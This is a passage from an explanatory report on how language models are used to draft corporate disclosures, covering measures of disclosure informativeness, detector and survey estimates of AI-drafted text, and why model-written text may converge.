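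Companies with larger economic changes modified their MD&As more, as they should. Stock prices also moved more when the modification score was higher, although analysts' earnings forecasts did not. From 1997 to 2006, the period Brown and Tucker studied, MD&As got longer, their modification scores fell, and stock prices reacted less to modifications. Brown and Tucker took this as a sign that MD&As had become less useful.

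The figures depend on software finding the MD&A inside each filing, which is difficult because companies vary the titles, order and layout of their sections. Brown and Tucker's software extracted the MD&A from 73% of 10-Ks, according to *Utilizing Pre-trained Language Models and Large Language Models for 10-K Items Segmentation* (Lu, Chien and colleagues, 2025). If software cuts a section off halfway one year and finds all of it the next, the company appears to have rewritten it. Lu and colleagues labeled 3,737 filings by hand and trained a model to find the section boundaries. On four important sections, including risk factors and MD&A, the model scored 0.98 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for traditional rules.

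Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen disputed the conclusion that the reports had become less useful. They examined the annual and quarterly reports of US listed companies from 1995 to 2014 and sorted the companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed from a year earlier. They calculated the return from buying shares in the fifth of companies with the smallest changes and betting against the fifth with the largest, holding each position for three months. When they gave larger companies more weight, this strategy earned up to 0.58% a month, or about 7% a year, after adjusting for well-known influences on share prices.

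Changes to risk factors were followed by the largest differences in returns, up to 1.88% a month. Cohen and colleagues call their section-by-section results suggestive because they varied with the method, so the paper's most dramatic result, the often-quoted 22% a year, is not its most reliable.

Their explanation is that changes usually contain bad news and that investors are slow to notice it. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and the positive ones preceded gains. For example, in its 10-K for 2009, the medical products maker Baxter changed a warning about possible "additional charges" for its Colleague infusion pump to one about "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react. Two months later, the press reported that the US Food and Drug Administration was tightening its rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter was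 recalling the Colleague. The shares lost more than 20% in about two weeks.

This signal works because companies normally copy last year's text, so a change suggests that someone had a reason to make it. Dyer and colleagues found that 67% of the words in the median 10-K were in sentences that shared an eight-word phrase with the company's previous report. Language models make rewriting much easier, so companies may start to change text without a reason.

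The Baxter sentence shows how badly this could distort a word count. Baxter kept all 15 words of the old sentence and added five, so the cosine similarity of the two versions, counting each word once, is 15 / √(15 × 20), or about 0.87. Suppose a model had instead reworded the old warning as "We may need to record further charges for Colleague in later years." Only five of those 12 words were in the original, so the similarity is about 0.37. By this measure, the meaningless rewording is a much larger change than the real warning.

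Across the market, rewording by models would make large changes in a report a weaker sign of news. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 companies have serious news and rewrite their reports heavily, while the others copy theirs from the year before. If a researcher picks the 200 reports with the largest changes, half will be from companies with news. Now suppose that the companies with news write the same reports, but 300 of the others let a model reword theirs just as heavily. There are then 400 reports with large changes, and if the researcher can't tell them apart, only about 50 of the 200 picked will be from companies with news, a quarter instead of half.

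Comparing embeddings would help recognize harmless paraphrases, but it might miss the addition of a word like "substantial". That word could also be lost before any comparison, since a model that shortened Baxter's new sentence might have removed it. And if a company told its drafting software to stay close to last year's style, the report could become even more repetitive.

Costello and colleagues point out an older flaw in the method. Deleting three pages of irrelevant text lowers a report's similarity to last year's, just as adding three pages of news does. So does adding paragraphs to a 10-K on matters that the company announced months ago in a press release. Investors learn nothing from the deletion or the old news, even though the report has changed a lot.

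### How investors react

Since informativeness is about what readers learn, it seems natural to look at what they do. The usual procedure is an event study. A researcher takes the return on a company's shares around the day of the filing and subtracts the return that one would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

If a company's shares fall 3% on a day when shares in a typical company with similar risks fall 1%, the abnormal return is −2%. Good and bad news would cancel out in an average, so researchers measuring how much information a text contained often ignore the sign of the return, or use trading volume instead.

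Brown and Tucker's dispute with Cohen and colleagues shows the main problem with this measure, which is that a weak price reaction can mean either that a text contained no news or that few people read it. Cohen and colleagues also found no average price reaction when companies filed changed reports, yet the changes predicted lower profits and bankruptcies. They cite evidence that people downloaded the average annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after its release, although many investors may get the reports elsewhere. When more investors downloaded the new and old reports together, presumably to compare them, the immediate reaction was stronger and the later drift weaker, which fits the idea that the information was available to investors who looked for it.

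A strong reaction is also hard to interpret, because companies often release their earnings at about the same time as the report, and prices respond to both. Wording can also affect investors in ways that have little to do with the facts. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* describes experiments in which more specific text about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. Being specific about the consequences did not have the same effect. So Firm A might attract investors by describing its flood zone precisely, even though the disclosure is a warning. This response may not be irrational if investors take precision as a sign of competent management.

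The market response to filings is most useful for studying AI drafting when researchers combine it with a measure of the text. If specific details disappear and the market also reacts less to the filings, it is more likely that information has been lost. A weaker reaction alone could mean that investors' software had already obtained the news from another source.

### The withdrawn "bloat" measure

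Language models have also given researchers new ways to measure disclosures. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, proposed asking one to summarize a text and seeing how much shorter it became:

bloat = (n − n*) / n,

where n is the length of the original and n* the length of the summary. A 10,000-word MD&A with a 2,500-word summary has a bloat of 0.75.

In the theory behind n*, each piece of a text has a relevance between 0 and 1, and a busy reader gains from the relevant part and loses time on the rest. In the simplest version, the ideal summary keeps every piece with a relevance above one half. In practice, Kim and colleagues used summaries that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote in response to a general request. They gave the example of a Disney earnings call in late 2022, after poor results, when the chief executive talked at length about Halloween celebrations at the theme parks.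 The model reduced nearly two paragraphs of this to one short sentence, and Disney's bloat was much higher than in earlier quarters.

Kim and colleagues reported that the summaries explained stock market reactions better than the full documents did, and that companies with more bloat had less efficient share prices. These findings are not reliable. A January 2024 draft carries a notice that its authors were re-examining the data and conclusions, and Nikolaev withdrew the paper on October 9, 2025. According to the withdrawal notice, one author had tried to replicate key results independently, and the analyses did not support the reported findings.

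The formula could still define padding, but there is no longer evidence that it predicts anything about markets. It would also be a poor test for the kind of loss in the Tampa example. The polished sentences are only ten words long, and a model could hardly shorten them, so they would have little bloat despite containing almost no information. The result also depends on which model writes the summary and how long its summaries are by default.

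### How surprising is the text?

*Uncovering Information*, by Nikolaev, Anna Costello and Bradford Levy, takes a different approach and uses separate models and data. It relies on the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 idea that a message is informative to the extent that its receiver did not expect it. If the receiver gave a message probability p beforehand, the message's information content is −log p, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A message with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits, and one that was certain carries none.

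Language models are well suited to this calculation because they estimate the probability of each token from the tokens before it. Adding up the information in every token gives the total for a disclosure D:

I(D) = −Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens).

Suppose a model trained on thousands of risk factors gives "operations" a probability of one half after "could disrupt our". The word adds 1 bit of information. If the model gives "Tampa" a probability of 1 in 1,024 after "Our", that word adds 10 bits. But the result should depend on what investors already know. If Firm A has mentioned its Tampa plant in every report for a decade, investors won't be surprised by "Tampa", but they may be surprised by "flood zone".

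Costello and colleagues therefore built a separate model for each company. They first trained a fairly small model from scratch on 35.5 billion tokens of corporate filings from before 2007, so that its training data contained nothing about later events. They then made a copy for each of the 500 companies in their sample and trained it further on that company's past filings. Whenever the company published a new filing, they measured how much information it contained, meaning how hard it was to predict with the company's model, and then trained the model on it before moving on to the next. They continued in this way through 2023, covering nearly 278,000 filings. To compare filings of different lengths, they used the average information per token. In an Apple filing from January 2007, the sentence about the launch of the iPhone and Apple TV was the hardest to predict, ahead of sentences about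 record revenue.

The measure also matched how investors behaved. Moving from the least surprising tenth of annual and quarterly reports to the most surprising tenth was associated with a 41.5% larger price reaction and 98.7% higher trading volume. Costello and colleagues also found relatively little new information in the bodies of these reports, and much more in attachments, such as contracts, and in the short reports that companies must file when something important happens. What looks like uninformative drafting in a 10-K may sometimes just mean that the company had already told investors its news.

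This measure comes closer than the others to the definition of informativeness as a change in the reader's beliefs. It is also nearly a numerical version of JD Supra's question of whether an AI tool could generate a company's risk factors.

The method's main weakness is that surprising text is not always useful. Typing errors and unusual synonyms for "risk" count as surprising because they are improbable. Costello and colleagues accept that some surprising content may be irrelevant to a particular decision. The method is also hard to apply at scale because every company needs its own model, which is why they studied 500 companies and not all of them.

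AI drafting could distort this measure in both directions. A company that switches from its lawyers' prose to a language model's may use many words that are new to its filings, so its first AI-drafted 10-K would score as highly informative under a model trained on the old reports. The following year, after the measuring model has been trained on the new style, the same kind of text would score as stale. The score could therefore jump and then drop without any change in what the company told its investors. Researchers could check for this by having a model reword a sample of old filings, keeping all the facts, and measuring how far the score moves.

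## How much disclosure text do language models draft?

Published estimates of AI drafting range from almost none to more than half, mostly because they measure different things. Some researchers run detection software on finished documents to estimate what share of the text a model wrote. Surveys ask people whether they or their companies use AI drafting tools, so they count people or companies, not words. A few executives have told reporters what their own companies do.

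### Estimating a share without judging any one sentence

Language models use some words more often than people do. Researchers can use this fact to estimate how much of a large collection of text came from a model. They measure how often a word occurs in sentences that people certainly wrote, such as those from before ChatGPT, and how often it occurs in sentences that they had a model write. New documents are a mixture of the two kinds. If α is the share of AI sentences, then

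observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency.

Suppose that "underscores" appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in this year's documents. If α is the share of this year's sentences that AI wrote, then 2 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 5, so α is 25%.

An estimate based on a single word is unreliable, because a news event or a fashion can make that word more common. Researchers therefore use many words and choose the α that makes the observed sentences most probable, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) applies this method to scientific papers and notes that critics consider simpler keyword counts arbitrary.

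The method can estimate the share of AI sentences quite precisely across a million sentences, but it doesn't show which ones they are. In the example, a sentence containing "underscores" has a 62.5% chance of being AI text, and 95% of the AI sentences don't contain the word. That evidence is far too weak to support an accusation against one company.

The estimate can also be precise but wrong if the reference frequencies are out of date. Suppose newer models use "underscores" in only 3% of their sentences. An observed frequency of 2% then means half the text is AI-written, but a researcher who still assumes 5% will report 25%. The estimate can also be too high if people pick up the models' vocabulary. If the human frequency has risen from 1% to 1.5% and the AI frequency is still 5%, the true share is only about 14%.

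### Press releases

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from the United Nations (UN), dated January 2022 to September 2024. The method attributed 2% to 3% of the text in corporate releases from before ChatGPT to language models, which gives a rough idea of how much human writing it misclassifies. The estimate began to rise a few months after ChatGPT's release. On Newswire, a distribution service, it peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. On PRNewswire, which larger corporations tend to use, it leveled off at about 16%.

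The widely quoted "nearly a quarter" is therefore the figure for one service, and it is a share of text. Scimex's headline, *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, presents it as a share of press releases, but a quarter of the text could mean that a model wrote every fourth release or a few sentences of each one.

The use of AI drafting seems to vary with company size and age. Liang and colleagues also examined job advertisements on LinkedIn, which aren't disclosures but come from many kinds of company. The AI share was 3% to 4% across all advertisements. Among small companies founded after 2015, it reached 10% to 15% for some types of job, but it typically stayed below 5% among small companies founded before 1980.

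Growth slowed markedly after 2023 in press releases and the other kinds of text studied. Liang and colleagues suggest that the organizations willing to use AI may already have been doing so, or that newer models' writing had become harder to distinguish from people's. The "underscores" example shows how the second explanation could produce a plateau in the estimates while real use kept growing. James Zou, who led the research, calls the estimates a likely lower bound because the method has trouble with AI text that people have heavily edited (news release from Cell Press, the journal's publisher, reproduced by Scimex).

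Press releases are also among the easier corporate texts to hand to a model. Some report earnings, but many announce a product or a new hire, and a marketing assistant can often publish those without asking a lawyer. 10-Ks, which executives must certify under threat of legal penalties, probably have a smaller share of AI text.

### Software that judges one passage at a time

Commercial AI-text detectors give each passage a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Most learn from examples of human and machine writing. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) describes another technique, in which a language model rewrites the passage and the software measures how much it changed. Models tend to change human writing more than machine writing, so a small change suggests that a model wrote the original. A developer can also build a hidden statistical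 pattern, or watermark, into a model's output, but this helps only if the drafter used that developer's model.

The best detectors are now very good at telling human passages from ones written entirely by AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages from before 2020 and had four language models write a counterpart to each. At a middling threshold, the detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written and missed between 1% and 3% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages. OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 but under 3% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. A free detector based on older technology wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages.

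These results don't carry over directly to disclosures. The passages were news articles, blog posts, novel excerpts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. Risk factors are written in a different style, and several lawyers may have revised them, each imitating the one before. Jabarian and Imas also compared passages by people with passages by models, but many disclosures mix the two. Some people also try to avoid detection. When Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that disguises machine writing, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories, although Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

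When language models draft few of the passages, even a low false alarm rate can make many of a detector's flags wrong. Suppose models drafted 500 of 10,000 passages (5%) and a detector catches 450 of them (90%). If it also flags 1% of the 9,500 human passages, it adds 95 false alarms, and about 83% of its 545 flags are correct. If it flags 5% of the human passages, it adds 475 false alarms and only about 49% of its flags are correct, so an investor who accused a company based on one flag would be wrong about half the time.

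The overall share can survive such errors, provided the researcher knows the error rates:

AI share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In the second case, the detector flags 9.25% of passages, and (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) gives the correct 5%. The false-alarm rate is easy to measure on old filings, such as 10-Ks from 2015, because they predate ChatGPT. The catch rate is harder to measure because it depends on which models companies use and how much people edit the output.

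It isn't obvious whether text that a model lightly edited should count as model-drafted. If a manager writes a paragraph and a model corrects the grammar, a detector may flag the whole paragraph. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) raises this doubt about Gillham's estimate that AI generated 10.86% of the articles on the blogs of 246 Fortune 500 companies, since some of those articles may be human work that a model only polished. Conversely, if a company's staff heavily edit a model's first draft, a detector may miss the model's involvement entirely.

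### Filings and earnings calls

To address the problem of unfamiliar text, the accounting researchers Blankespoor, deHaan and Li first tested a commercial detector on realistic samples of disclosures, and found that it reliably detected even very small amounts of AI writing. They then applied it to five kinds of real disclosure through 2024: earnings press releases, the prepared remarks in earnings calls, risk factors, MD&As and the filings that companies make before first selling shares to the public. All five contained statistically significant amounts of AI text. The highest estimate for 2024 was 4.5% of new text, and trade articles such as CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* have since repeated the figure.

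The 4.5% estimate applies only to new text. In the median 10-K that Dyer and colleagues studied, about 67% of the words were in sentences that reused a long phrase from the year before. If 4.5% of the remaining third came from a model, that is about 1.5% of the whole document. The true figure for a typical 10-K in 2024 may have been lower still, because 4.5% was the highest of the five estimates.

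This probably helps explain an apparent conflict with less formal work. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites analyses by Denain that found AI text in earnings-call remarks but little sign of it in SEC filings. A true share of 1.5% would be hard to detect with a method that attributes 2% or 3% of purely human text to AI, as Liang and colleagues' did with press releases. Researchers who set aside the old text first have a much better chance of detecting it. Esade reports a 38% rise in AI-flagged sentences in US risk factors, but that is a relative increase, so the share itself could still be small.

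Earnings calls help test the detectors because managers script only part of what they say. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* (Irons, 2025) used two commercial detectors and found a significant increase in AI-like text in prepared remarks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023, but none in managers' answers to questions. If executives had begun to talk more like chatbots, or if the detectors had been reacting to new business topics, the answers should have changed too. *More Than Human*, a study of calls from 2015 to 2024, also found that AI-generated language was widespread and becoming more common across companies and industries.

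Irons found AI-like text more often at smaller and younger companies, the same pattern as in the job advertisements. The AI-like text was more positive, expressed less uncertainty and contained more statements about the future. *More Than Human* also describes AI-generated language as more positive, and adds that it is more sophisticated. According to Esade's *GenAI and ESG*, Blankespoor found that reports with AI writing were more positive and harder to read, and that companies used AI most where drafting is costly, as in the MD&A.

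Companies may be using polished prose to hide bad news, as Esade's article suggests, but these comparisons can't establish that. A young software company with fast-growing sales has good reasons to sound positive and is also likely to try a new drafting tool early.

The analysts who read these disclosures seem to have been much slower to use AI in their own published work. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) used Pangram to check 32,516 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024. Only 105, about 0.3%, contained measurable AI text, and 29 of those were wholly AI-generated or AI-assisted. At rates this low, the result depends on the choice of detector. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, GPTZero's rate in Jabarian and Imas's tests, would have flagged about 230 reports even if none contained AI text, more than twice as many as Pangram did.

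### What companies tell surveys

The Financial Reporting Council's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting* is more recent than any of these estimates. The Council (FRC), the UK regulator of auditors and company reporting, commissioned researchers at Lancaster University. They received 103 responses to an online survey between February 17 and April 21, 2026, and interviewed 39 people who prepare company reports or work closely with those who do.

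In the survey, 39% of organizations said they currently used generative AI, which includes language models, in their reporting. Another 31% were piloting it, and 18% were considering it within a year. The FRC also reports that 61% of "survey respondents" used it to draft narrative sections. This can't be 61% of all respondents if only 39% were users, and the FRC gives some neighboring figures as percentages of generative AI users.

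The possible readings are far apart:

| If the 61% refers to | Share of all respondents drafting narrative with AI |
|---|---|
| Current users only (39%) | about 24% |
| Current users and pilots (70%) | about 43% |
| All respondents | 61% |

The last reading would require nearly everyone using or piloting the software to be drafting narrative with it. That is possible, but one of the lower figures seems more likely. The 39% is also uncertain because of the sample. Even a random sample of 103 organizations would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. But these respondents came from a commercial panel, emails to investor-relations staff at large companies, and appeals by the FRC and professional bodies, and people interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it.

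The interviewees were more cautious. Some called their use "experimenting" or "dabbling". When they used AI for narrative, they mostly used it for basic first drafts, such as updating last year's text or describing a chart, and for sections that exist mainly to comply with a rule. They were reluctant to use it for management's opinions, partly because they feared errors and partly because they wanted investors to hear the managers' own voice.

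Seniority may explain some of the difference. Senior staff reported AI drafting significantly less often than junior staff did, and the FRC suggests that senior staff may not see how first drafts are written. The interviews were mainly with senior people, so they could understate how common AI drafting is. If a junior accountant pastes last year's paragraph into Copilot and submits the result, the finance director may believe that nobody used AI.

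Only 44% of companies in the survey had made human oversight mandatory, although participants often described human review as essential. The other 56% may still review drafts without requiring it. Among users, 91% had company-approved enterprise tools, but 24% also used public ones, which could expose confidential results.

American surveys have similar ambiguities. CommPRO cites a 2025 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute in which nearly 60% of practitioners used AI in their work, but that could mean summarizing a competitor's earnings call rather than drafting disclosures. At a Financial Executives International event in April 2025, 28% of attendees said they used generative AI to help prepare external reports such as 10-Ks, 16% said they used it extensively, and 57% said they didn't use it. These figures add up to 101%, so presumably each attendee chose one answer and the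 percentages were rounded. That would mean about 44% used it to some extent.

High survey figures and low detector figures can both be true. If 40% of companies had a model write a tenth of their new text and the others used none, 4% of all new text would be AI-drafted, close to the highest estimate by Blankespoor, deHaan and Li. The surveys are also more recent, so growth in use may explain some of the difference.

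### Companies that describe their own drafting

Few companies have said publicly how they use AI to write filings, and US companies have no specific duty to do so. *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here’s Why That Matters* (Maurer, Wall Street Journal, fall 2025) gives one of the clearest accounts. Thad Trent, the chief financial officer of the chip-component maker ON Semiconductor, said that the company used to ask AI for one paragraph of a section but was getting to the point of "Write the whole section for me". The AI was improving, especially at the MD&A, and the manager responsible for regulatory reports needed to edit its drafts less and less. With AI also helping elsewhere in the process, the company had cut the time between closing its books and reporting results from ten days to about eight, and hoped to reach six.

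Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells computing equipment to businesses, was at an earlier stage. It used AI to predict analysts' questions and to study the tone of executives' answers. According to Maurer, it was preparing to have a model write a first draft of its financial statements, possibly for the quarter ending in January. Slack-Jorgensen (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*, described this plan as existing practice, writing on November 3 that both companies were already generating first drafts this way.

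David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, went further and said that AI could complete 95% of an S-1, the document a company files before going public, in minutes. Many articles on the subject repeat this. The claim is about what the software can do, and doesn't show how many S-1s companies prepare that way or how much of the lawyers' time goes into the other 5%.

These accounts are most useful for details that detectors can't identify, such as who edits the draft and what information the software is given. They are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because a company proud of its efficiency has more reason to talk to a reporter than one unsure whether its lawyers would approve.

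### A phrase on the rise

Reporters at Barron's used a simpler detection method, counting documents from large US companies that contained the construction "it's not X, it's Y", which many people now associate with chatbots. The Decoder reports that they searched press releases, SEC filings and call transcripts in a commercial library, and found about 46 such documents in 2022, 49 in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025.

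*Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) notes that Citizens Financial Group and the software company Synopsys, both of which Barron's had quoted using the phrase, said their communications teams used AI assistance. But Schwab said its sentence was "100% human-generated", and an AI-detection company called the phrase "no smoking gun". Language models presumably learned the phrase from people, who were already overusing it.

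The count has worse problems as a measure of adoption. It has no denominator, so it would rise if the library added more documents. And 208 is not many, since 500 companies with four earnings calls a year produce 2,000 transcripts, not including press releases. The timing also fits badly with Liang and colleagues' finding that AI text in press releases surged in 2023 and then leveled off. Use of the phrase barely changed in 2023 and rose sharply afterward. Perhaps later models used it more often than the first ChatGPT did, in which case the count partly reflects differences between models. Executives may also have picked it up from other things they read.

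### Public bodies, and the years since 2024

For institutions other than companies, UN press releases provide the clearest figures. Liang and colleagues estimated that the AI share of the text in these releases rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 10.1% by the third quarter of that year and 13.7% a year later. The share was about 20% for UN teams in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 11% to 14% for teams in most other regions. But these releases are news items from country offices, so they don't show how an agency writes its annual report or how a city describes its debts to lenders.

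Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much government text language models draft. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, a pilot study of documents from two governments, describes such measurement as a gap in earlier research. Language is an obstacle in many countries. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* notes that there is no publicly available detector built specifically for Swedish, nor any data set for training one. There also doesn't appear to be an established estimate for the safety reports AI developers publish about their own models.

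The larger gap is that the main detector estimates for company filings and calls stop at the end of 2024. Search Engine Journal reports an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that AI was the main author of 49.9% of new English-language web articles in the first quarter of 2026. That figure is weak evidence about 10-Ks, since many web articles are cheap to produce and nobody certifies them. But ON Semiconductor moved from single paragraphs to whole sections largely in 2025, so 4.5% is probably too low for the filings that companies are writing now.

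## Why would language models make disclosures converge?

A company's disclosure can end up sounding like its competitors' even if nobody involved has read a competitor's filing. Disclosures are drafted in several steps, and at each one a detail can drop out or a common phrase can replace an unusual one. Lawyers also lose details, but their habits differ, whereas a model that serves thousands of companies may drop the same kind of detail for all of them.

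Suppose a frozen-food company rents its only cold-storage warehouse, on a lease that ends in 18 months. Investors would want to know this, but whether they find out depends on how the company drafts its 10-K.

### How models come to prefer common wording

Language models' training text can include filings from the SEC's website. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that training a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text favors dominant language patterns. If the warehouse risks in old filings are mostly fires, floods and power cuts, a model that drafts a paragraph about warehouse risks will probably cover the same three.

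Prediction alone need not reduce the variety of wording across the market. Suppose that 60% of filings warn that something "could" harm the business and 40% that it "may". A model that chose words exactly as often as it had seen them would keep that mix, although each company would lose its own habit. The mix narrows if the software favors likelier words, which depends on a setting called temperature. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5, the share of "could" rises from 60% to

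0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%,

and at 0.2 it rises to about 88%.

Developers also tune their models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model produce more of what they prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that this greatly overrepresents the majority's choice. With two options and the usual assumptions,

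new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

where p is the share of raters who prefer the first option, and a small β lets training move the model far from its earlier habits. Suppose a model used two synonyms equally often and 60% of raters preferred one of them. If β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model would use that word about 98% of the time. The raters were close to indifferent, yet the other word has almost disappeared.

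Raters also seem to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that, between equally correct answers, raters tend to choose the one to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability. It also cites a study in which RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, even across different source texts. This is worrying for disclosures because condensing a long internal report is an obvious use for a drafting tool. But tuned models don't always lose variety, according to the paper. Depending on the model and the data, some produce text that is more varied than the human writing they were meant to match.

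Whether the lease is disclosed probably depends more on the drafter's instructions than on any of this. If the drafter at the frozen-food company types "write a risk factor about our warehouse", the model has no information about the lease. Adding three competitors' risk factors as examples could make matters worse, because they give the model a list of suitable subjects, which won't include leases if the competitors own their warehouses. Drafters imitated competitors in this way (mimetic isomorphism) long before they had language models, but reading and adapting three rivals' reports took an afternoon, and a model makes it much faster.

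### What polishing does to a text

Many companies will write their own paragraph and ask a model only to improve it. Sourati and colleagues tested this use on other kinds of writing in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They took 1,000 stories from the discussion site Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They then scored the complexity of the writing in every text and calculated the variance of the scores to measure how much the texts differed.

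Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting reduced this variance by 21% to 50%. Their article gives detailed results for twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text, and the variance fell significantly in ten. In one of the other two, it fell by about a sixth, which could have been chance. In the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, it rose by about 23%. Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), repeats the range but omits these exceptions. All three models tested are now several generations old.

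The rewrites apparently preserved the meaning of the originals, since the embeddings of the two texts had a similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases. But embeddings can miss the loss of details. In one of the article's examples, the narrator struggles against leather bindings that hold the wrists and ankles to a wooden chair. Asked for a more concise version, GPT-3.5 kept the straps and the chair but removed the leather, the wood, the wrists and the ankles. A reader of the story loses little, but a lender would lose more if the same kind of edit removed the name of a warehouse and the date its lease ends from a disclosure.

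Rewriting also weakened traces of the author in the text. Software that guesses authors' traits, such as age group and personality, was about six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten versions. This is a reason to share the FRC interviewees' reluctance to let AI write management's opinions.

Sourati and colleagues also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in about 778,000 stories, abstracts and local news articles. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, and afterward they did so almost three times as fast. Increases in AI-written text predicted later falls in variance for the stories and the abstracts, but not for the news. Sourati and colleagues suggest that professional editing may have protected the news articles. The news data also ended only a year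 after ChatGPT appeared, which may have been too soon to see the effect. More professionals review a 10-K than a Reddit story, so the result for news may be the better guide to disclosures.

The wording of the request can change how much a language model makes texts converge. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* A larger model, GPT-5, scored every version on a five-point scale for qualities such as cohesion (how well the parts connect) and depth of argument. The table shows how much the variance of these scores changed from the students' originals.

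| Instruction to the model | Cohesion | Depth of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the essay | −78% | −47% |
| Rewrite it in your own way | −69% | −52% |
| Strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and improve coherence | −68% | +89% |

The essays converged in cohesion mostly by improving. After a plain request to improve them, the average cohesion score rose from 2.09 to 4.07 for the weakest third and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the strongest third. Few readers would miss badly organized essays, or badly organized MD&As. Depth of argument is closer to what matters in a disclosure. The vague requests made the essays more alike in depth, while the specific request made them differ more.

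These are variances of scores, so we can't tell from them whether two essays made the same argument. Inoshita and colleagues also used one OpenAI model to grade another's writing, and the two may share biases. Even so, the results are a reason to be wary of the instruction "please improve this", because it leaves the definition of improvement to the model.

### Different models, similar answers

Companies' disclosures may grow alike even if the companies use different models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a slogan or a product description, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. The average similarity between the embeddings of one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models' answers, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

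Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from rival developers in different countries, both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data, or training on other models' output, as possible causes, but developers disclose too little about their methods to establish the cause.

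Two answers to the same request are bound to be somewhat alike, whoever writes them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that Jiang and colleagues made too little allowance for this. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of those also had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but a good part of the original figure reflects the shared subject. Neither team collected answers from people, so we don't know how much more varied those would have been.

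Counting ideas avoids the problem of the shared subject. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in about 90% of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team supplied. The remaining answers used many less common comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle.

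Schaeffer and colleagues see reason for hope in this, because the unusual ideas are already in the models' answers and better instructions can bring them out. In their tests, different prompts reliably increased the variety of the output. But this variety is of limited use in a disclosure. A model told to avoid the obvious warehouse risks might list earthquakes and rats instead of fires, and still omit the lease because it has no information about it.

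### Who edits the draft

A person will usually read the model's draft before a company publishes it, but how much that helps seems to depend on what the person is allowed to do. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied short stories written in steps, with a plan, a first draft, and then two rounds of review and revision. Either a new person or OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did each step. The study measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between stories that started from the same prompt.

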